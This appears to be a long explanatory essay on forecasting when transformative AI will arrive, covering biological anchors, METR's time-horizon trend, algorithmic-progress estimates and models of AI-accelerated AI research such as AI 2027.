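Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report uses more evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to work out when human-level AI would arrive. To answer this, Cotra asked in what year a project could first afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running.

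Nobody knew how much computation that would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. The question has several reasonable answers, which are the anchors. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of their medians, which assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed (FLOP) | Weight |
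|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
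| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all of these are far too low.

For the evolution anchor, the highest, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, the lowest, the raw calculation came to about 10^27. Cotra thought this was too low, because engineers' early versions of something are usually less efficient than nature's, and because it would have implied that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, had a fair chance of being transformative.

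Cotra put most of the weight on the three neural network anchors. They all assume a network that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain, but they differ in how much experience it needs. This depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it could take months for one learning to run a research program, and each lesson would then require correspondingly more computation. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast, and it accounts for the 100,000-fold difference between the short and long horizons.

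### From a compute gap to a date

The rest of Cotra's work estimated when somebody could afford the computation needed. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years, down to a floor that varied by anchor. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold, and that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

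Together these assumptions multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year (1.3 for algorithms, 1.3 for prices and 1.4 for spending, before rounding). If the requirement is G times what developers can manage now, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the gap closes in ln G ÷ ln g years. GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was 300 billion times that. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the gap takes 29 years to close, until about 2049.

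This calculation is cruder than Cotra's but gives a similar result. Cotra's full model allowed for faster growth before 2025 and for later limits on each trend. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that these results had been close to Cotra's overall view in 2020, with about a 15% chance by 2036. By the time of the update, Cotra's median had moved to 2040.

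Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, tries to explain what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. It uses a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra's model and a later one by Davidson with what had happened since. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in this period, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly good. Their main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled each year.

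Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least attention. The estimate relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, because researchers can aim directly at a fixed benchmark but not at a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Even without that adjustment, the estimate would have been well short of threefold a year.

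At 10.7-fold growth a year, the 300-billion-fold gap closes in 11 years instead of 29, so the forecast date moves from 2049 to 2031. Crox's more careful recalculation of Davidson's model gave 2030.

The anchors, which readers found the strangest part of the report, affect the forecast less than the growth rate does. Faster growth also makes the choice among them less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 33 years to cross at 2.5-fold annual growth but less than 13 at 10.7-fold. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

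### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the whole approach was unsound. According to Astral Codex Ten, he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but people could by 1920, and a discovery like that is hard to represent as a yearly percentage gain in efficiency. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late, because if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first.

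Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the skeptics' specific criticisms in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, but still found the method useful for setting limits. Epoch AI's reason for reading it this way is that training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on the date when any approach will work. Cotra had similarly said that researchers would probably have found other routes by the later years. For the near term, Cotra thought the model was too optimistic because regulation and other obstacles could cause delays.

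This reply is a large concession, because most people who cited the report treated 2050 as a median rather than an upper bound. Yudkowsky could accept 2050 as an upper bound and still call it far too late as a median.

Alexander's reply draws on six more years of evidence. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and most of the progress since 2020 can be described as more computation used more efficiently. The closest thing to an exception is the models that reason at length before answering, which arrived in 2024, but Alexander doesn't think they are the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that 2050 was too late, but so far this is because deep learning produced results sooner than Cotra expected, rather than because a better alternative appeared.

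Two other critics traced the weakness to specific inputs. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that despite its detail, the forecast depended on one or two inputs, mainly Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and chip prices instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The dates of 2031 and 2049 above come from the same anchor and starting point, so a forecaster unsure of the growth rate would have needed a distribution at least as wide as the gap between them.

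### What the compute models date

Cotra estimated the year in which training a transformative model becomes affordable. Somebody would still have to train it, and people would have to use it, before it changed anything. The anchors also provide little information about which capability that much computation would produce. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors for a somewhat different definition. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky applies the forecast to AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Alexander treats it as a forecast of AGI. The same date has been applied to all these end states, though they could be years apart.

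Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model estimates when AI could perform all cognitive tasks, and also when it could perform 20% of them. Davidson kept Cotra's general approach but assumed that AI would take over part of the work of improving AI, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach for Epoch AI in 2023, and it uses no comparison with the brain. As developers use more training compute, a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly regular curve. Barnett and Besiroglu converted the remaining error into the amount of text that a perfect judge would need to read to tell the model's writing from a human's. If each word provides 0.001 units of evidence on average, the judge needs about 2,200 words to become 90% sure (ln 9 ÷ 0.001). More training compute reduces the evidence in each word, so the judge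 has to read more. A model that could pass for a scientist over the length of a whole paper could presumably have written the paper, so the compute needed to reach that point is an upper limit on what it takes to automate such work. The end state is written work of a chosen length that nobody can distinguish from an expert's, and it doesn't cover anything a person does away from a keyboard.

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model projects automation and economic growth over time under assumptions the user chooses. In the model, AI automates a larger share of the economy's tasks as effective compute grows. This raises output, and investors spend part of the extra output on more compute. The model has no single moment at which AGI arrives, but the user can pick one, such as the year when half of all tasks are automated.

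### How fast algorithms improve

All of these forecasting models need a rate of algorithmic progress, and the error in Cotra's forecast shows how much their forecasts depend on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough recent estimate. It uses 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks to place the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties on a single scale. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5's is 2.65.

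They then assumed that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where k measures how much capability rises with compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they needed families of models built the same way at different sizes, and they had enough data for only three, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points of capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6, a developer could reach the same capability each year with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

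The estimate is very uncertain. It is about fivefold for the first Llama family, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for the third, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. They distrust the twentyfold result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they looked only at the models with the best algorithms for their time, whether or not these were the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

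In their figures, the leading models improved by a total of 0.55 points a year. If algorithms contributed about 0.3 points of that, growth in training compute contributed the other 0.25, which corresponds to four to five times more compute each year.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of yearly gains in training efficiency. Patel and Han paired public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, trained small models on the combinations and tested them on fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

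Patel and Han's finding doesn't necessarily contradict the sixfold estimate. They studied only pre-training, with published methods, and used at most 10^19 operations. Many improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Ho and colleagues had to assume no such difference because they lacked the data to test for it. If the difference exists, some of the gains they attribute to better algorithms appeared only because training runs were getting bigger, and the sixfold rate would fall if the runs stopped growing.

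Most of the gain Patel and Han measured came from finding and filtering better text. This also matters to forecasters, because these gains may not continue at the same rate as those from new ideas for model designs.

### Frontier models with less compute than expected

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable anywhere at the time. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress, and the total includes post-training. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

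Training compute rose from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to 10^26 in six years, a thousandfold increase, or a little over threefold a year. So at least for these models, compute grew more slowly than many forecasters assumed, and better algorithms accounted for more of the progress. Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress may be too low. Their method uses outside estimates of training compute, and if those are too high for recent models, it underestimates how much the algorithms contributed.

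A forecaster can redo Cotra's calculation from 2026. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, six years of progress make each operation worth about 47,000 operations in 2020, so a training run of 10^26 operations has an effective compute of about 5 × 10^30 operations at 2020 efficiency. That is well above the lifetime anchor, which therefore looks too low to anyone who doesn't think today's models are already transformative. The short-horizon anchor is about 20 times higher than this effective compute, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 6,400 times higher.

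Many of the Claude models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, so a 10,000-fold gap is a reasonable round number for the medium-horizon anchor. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the gap closes in about 2.9 years (ln 10,000 ÷ ln 24), in late 2029. If training compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the gap closes in 5.1 years, in early 2032. An end to the growth in training compute would therefore delay the forecast date by only about two years, unless the algorithms need bigger training runs to show their benefits.

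These dates are less certain than they look, because the calculation compounds the sixfold annual rate over six years before the forecast begins. If the true rate is at the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, there has been no algorithmic progress since 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is still a factor of 300 million away. If it is at the high end, 50-fold a year, developers passed the anchor some time ago. Kaplan's disclosure makes the low end implausible, but fourfold and ninefold annual rates are both quite believable, and compounded over six years they differ by a factor of about 130.

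Another difficulty is that effective compute may no longer be one quantity. Kaplan compared several models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but a worse score, 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning had made the difference, which complicates the Direct Approach because it starts from prediction error.

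The evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while progress in measured capabilities had not sped up as much. Researchers don't yet agree on why. A forecaster tracking loss would have concluded that AGI had suddenly come much closer, while one tracking capability scores would have seen a smaller change.

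## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who trust neither prediction error nor benchmark scores can measure a model's ability in human working time. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Horizons have grown at a fairly steady rate since 2019, which makes the trend tempting to extrapolate. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

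### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 automatically marked tasks for AI models. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes them nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite a program for testing trading strategies, with the aim of making it run 30 times faster.

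METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

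Next, AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the probability of success:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so they are even on a task as long as the horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and if β is 0.86, the model has those odds on tasks one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of two hours. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

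Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years. The line fitted to all 12 leading models shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months.

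METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. Nor does the horizon imply an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a task as long only if its length comes from later steps depending on earlier ones, so a thousand one-hour math problems aren't a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

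### The record so far

METR has revised its set of tasks twice since the original paper.

| Version | Tasks | Doubling time | Longest 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | 170 | 207 days since 2019 | 110 minutes (o3) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 196 days since 2019, 89 days since 2024 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Update of 20 November 2026 | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 27 hours |

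METR's estimate of the trend changed when it changed its test tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the older tasks. Estimates for the same models also changed, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new set is better but concedes that it probably measures a slightly different quantity.

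METR then began to run out of tasks long enough to measure new models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. In May 2026, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

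Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore used harder tasks and found that the best public models had reached 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. Opus 4.5 had reached five hours a year earlier, but on a different set of tasks. The doubling time calculated from these two figures, about five months instead of 3.6, is thus not enough to establish how fast horizons are growing.

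The old seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and the new 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by ten. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, predicted that the fast rate would end in 2026 or 2027, arguing that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and couldn't keep doing so once it took a sizable share of their computing budgets. The November doubling time shows no such slowdown. One commenter thought the 80% horizons had already returned to a slower trend after o3, and another said that some METR staff suspected noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

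### Extending the line from 27 hours

If the time horizon of AI models doubles every d months, it will grow from 27 hours to H hours in d × log₂(H ÷ 27) months.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months, to September 2027 | 18 months, to mid-2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, to autumn 2028 | 43 months, to mid-2030 |

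In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month of work sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the date in the slow column now falls at the early end of that range.

These dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, reaching the same task lengths at 80% takes another 2.3 doublings, or about 8 months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one.

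### How long a task must an Automated Coder complete?

Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI needs to be an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon is enough. Programmers divide most large projects into pieces, so an AI that could complete month-long pieces might be able to handle all of a company's code. But an AI that could complete year-long tasks from a written specification might still fail at the job, because much of the job is deciding what to specify.

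Forecasters have to choose a figure anyway, and their choices differ widely. Kokotajlo chose one year and Lifland chose 125 years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had cut his figure from three years because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was one of several changes that moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The table starts from an assumed 80% horizon of 5.4 hours (a fifth of 27 hours) in November 2026. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

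| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work year | June 2029 | November 2031 | September 2028 |
| 3 work years | December 2029 | October 2032 | November 2028 |
| 125 work years | July 2031 | December 2035 | April 2029 |

If the time horizon keeps doubling at the current rate, Kokotajlo's reduction of the required horizon from three years to one makes the forecast date about six months earlier, while Lifland's requirement of 125 years makes it about two years later than Kokotajlo's. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from one year to 125 in about seven months, so the choice of requirement would hardly matter. The doubling times would then add up to only 36 months, however many doublings there are, and the horizon would become infinite in November 2029.

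There is a reasonable case for growth that leads to an infinite horizon. A person probably needs few new skills to go from five-year projects to ten-year ones, but may need several to go from five-minute tasks to ten-minute ones. If AI is similar, later doublings should be easier. They could also be harder, because feedback on very long projects is scarce and models may have little to learn from. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the forecast date for a one-year horizon would move from June 2029 to August 2030, and the date for a 125-year horizon would move to early 2037.

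Small changes in this assumption can greatly change a forecast. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note, Thomas Kwa pointed out that the AI Futures Project's model has a single parameter for whether growth is faster than exponential. Changing that parameter alone could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter well, so he left horizons out of his simpler model of AI research.

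When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, they led with an estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's progress, much of it due to AI, rather than a new measurement of the length of tasks AI can complete.

### Whether progress has been speeding up

The historical data can't yet settle how the curve bends. METR says an exponential fitted its horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a curve that shoots up to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more recent data in April, using four measures of capability:

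- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, compared their predictions with the next six months of data, then added another data point and repeated the process. This tests forecasting ability better than checking which curve fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

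Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. WeirdML didn't, perhaps because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, or because it has only about a year of data from before the speed-up.

Across the three measures that accelerated, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On METR's logarithmic scale, a straight line means a constant doubling time. So if the two-line model is right, progress sped up once, around 2024, and there is no reason in the data to expect each future doubling to be quicker than the last. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

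### How reliable the human times are

METR's testers start each task with little background, while a company's programmers already know its code. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, work that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

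METR accepts the point and advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. But an Automated Coder has to replace the maintainers. A forecaster who measures tasks in maintainers' hours has to add another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would take 8 to 15 months at the current rate.

In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November update are also estimates. Timing people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over $1 million.

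In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. This supports METR's usual reply to complaints about its wide intervals, that errors in the tasks affect all models in much the same way, so the slope is more reliable than any single point. However, the doubling time could itself be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

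At the current rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon shifts a forecast by only about four months. Using human time as the scale for difficulty is a more serious problem. An exponential trend in horizons is a steady trend in ability only if every doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

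Leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 was at under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at about an hour. Some of the speed-up in those years may therefore have come from the tasks rather than the models. Today's models are far past 30 minutes, but tasks of several weeks could include another easy stretch, or a hard one. Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. A higher benchmark score is evidence that one model is better than another, but it may not show how much better, which a forecaster needs to know to extend a trend line.

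### Work without an automatic score

METR's original tasks are all scored automatically, so they are the kind of work best suited to reinforcement learning. To estimate how much this overstates the models' abilities, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks.

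METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth but very different horizons in other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This matters most for an end state such as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, whose date depends on the weakest field. A field with a horizon a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, which is a lag of three years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and almost six if it doubles every seven.

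The November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. The models' designs had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

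This evidence is thin, but it bears directly on the difference between two end states. An Automated Coder mostly does work that somebody can check by running it, while a Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, and designing a useful evaluation is a fair example of work that requires it. The progress over the year suggests that models' judgment is improving, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from a move between two verbal grades. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that METR has only a few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

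As another check, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, Naam estimated that the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons Naam inferred from the same models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

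Those ratios are rough, because METR didn't measure the longer horizons directly and employees sometimes give AI tasks that nobody could complete. Employees also know their own projects, so the gap between contractors and maintainers could account for a good part of the difference. A constant 33-fold gap would delay any given horizon by about 18 months at the current rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, horizons on real work will take longer to double than METR's, and the delay will keep growing.

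## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

A forecaster who extends a trend line assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue at the same pace, which is doubtful for AI research because AI systems now do part of the work. If better AI systems speed up research, the next ones arrive sooner and speed it up further. Several forecasters have modelled this feedback loop mathematically, and some of their models give earlier dates than any other method.

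### The feedback loop and its limits

An AI company needs both labor and computing power to improve its algorithms. A researcher has an idea, writes the code, tests it on a small model and, if it works, tries it on a bigger one. AI can supply more of the labor, but it doesn't supply more chips, so staff with ten times as many ideas to test would still have to wait for the same machines.

Economists often represent this kind of production with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

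research output = labor^a × compute^(1−a)

With the same compute, ten times the labor produces 3.2 times as much research if a is 0.5 (10^0.5), but only 1.6 times as much if a is 0.2.

AI also speeds up only the tasks it can do. If AI instantly does half of a researcher's work, the researcher finishes at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI instantly does a share f of the work, the maximum speedup is 1/(1−f), which programmers call Amdahl's law. This maximum is ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles it, as does going from zero to 50%.

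Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^b times as much research as the last, AI does all the labor, and the company buys no more chips. Each doubling then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which raises research output by a factor of 2^a. If a is larger than b, each doubling takes less time than the last. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.4, each takes about 7% less time. With b at 0.7, each takes about 15% more.

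Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion or a software-only singularity. Nobody has measured a or b well enough to know which case applies.

### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

The best-known account of the feedback loop is *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that people often talked about an AI takeover without working through what it would look like. In the scenario, AI makes a fictional company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, four times faster by March 2027 and about 50 times faster by that September.

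A separate timelines model supported the dates. It forecast when a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder (AC), would arrive. One of its methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons and gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal published a long critique of this model, pointing out that its curve becomes infinite by a certain date however short the horizon is today, so a forecaster who used it could be badly wrong about current AI and get almost the same answer. titotal also argued that the curve fitted the older data poorly, that the model's allowance for AI-assisted research was inconsistent with past progress, and that a graph the team had circulated didn't show a curve from the model.

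Lifland accepted several of these points. The team corrected the allowance for AI-assisted research, which moved the model's dates later, but still expected horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he already suspected that the model contained mistakes nobody had found.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

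The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025 with a three-stage one. In the first stage, AI takes over coding until it reaches AC. The model calculates how many experiments the company can run from its computing power and the combined coding labor of human programmers and AI agents.

The forecasters model the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the forecasters think AI will eventually do all of the coding, and a curve that leveled off at 100% would never reach that point.

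In the second stage, AI gets better at choosing experiments until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Better research taste partly makes up for the shortage of chips, because a company learns more from the same number of experiments. In the third stage, from SAR to superintelligence, progress accelerates or fades depending on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

Until August 2026, the forecasting model left training runs out of this loop, although a better algorithm doesn't make a company's AI researchers smarter until someone trains a new model with it. The forecasters added the training runs that month, and the later stages slowed somewhat.

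### Extrapolating uplift

The original version used time horizons to estimate how capable an AC must be, so its estimate depended on the disputed question of whether an AC needs a horizon of one year or 125 years. In August the forecasters added two alternatives to time horizons, revenue and coding uplift.

They guess how much revenue a leading AI company will have when it first has an AC. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has recently been rising by about 15 points a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company reserves for customers.

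The forecasters prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate (uplift − 1), the extra work done thanks to AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August 2026 and that an AC would correspond to 20x. The quantity (uplift − 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). He thought each doubling would take five months, so the AC would arrive 21 months later, in about May 2028.

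The table shows how many months the same calculation gives with other inputs.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift at AC | Doublings | At 3.5 months each | At 5 months each | At 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 20x | 6.6 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2x | 20x | 4.25 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 2x | 32x | 5.0 | 17 | 25 | 40 |
| 4x | 20x | 2.7 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

The full model's middle estimate for AC is 32x, and using it instead of 20x adds only about four months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. This low sensitivity is the main advantage over time horizons, where the choice of requirement can move the date by years. But the date does depend a good deal on the current uplift and its doubling time, and the evidence for both is poor.

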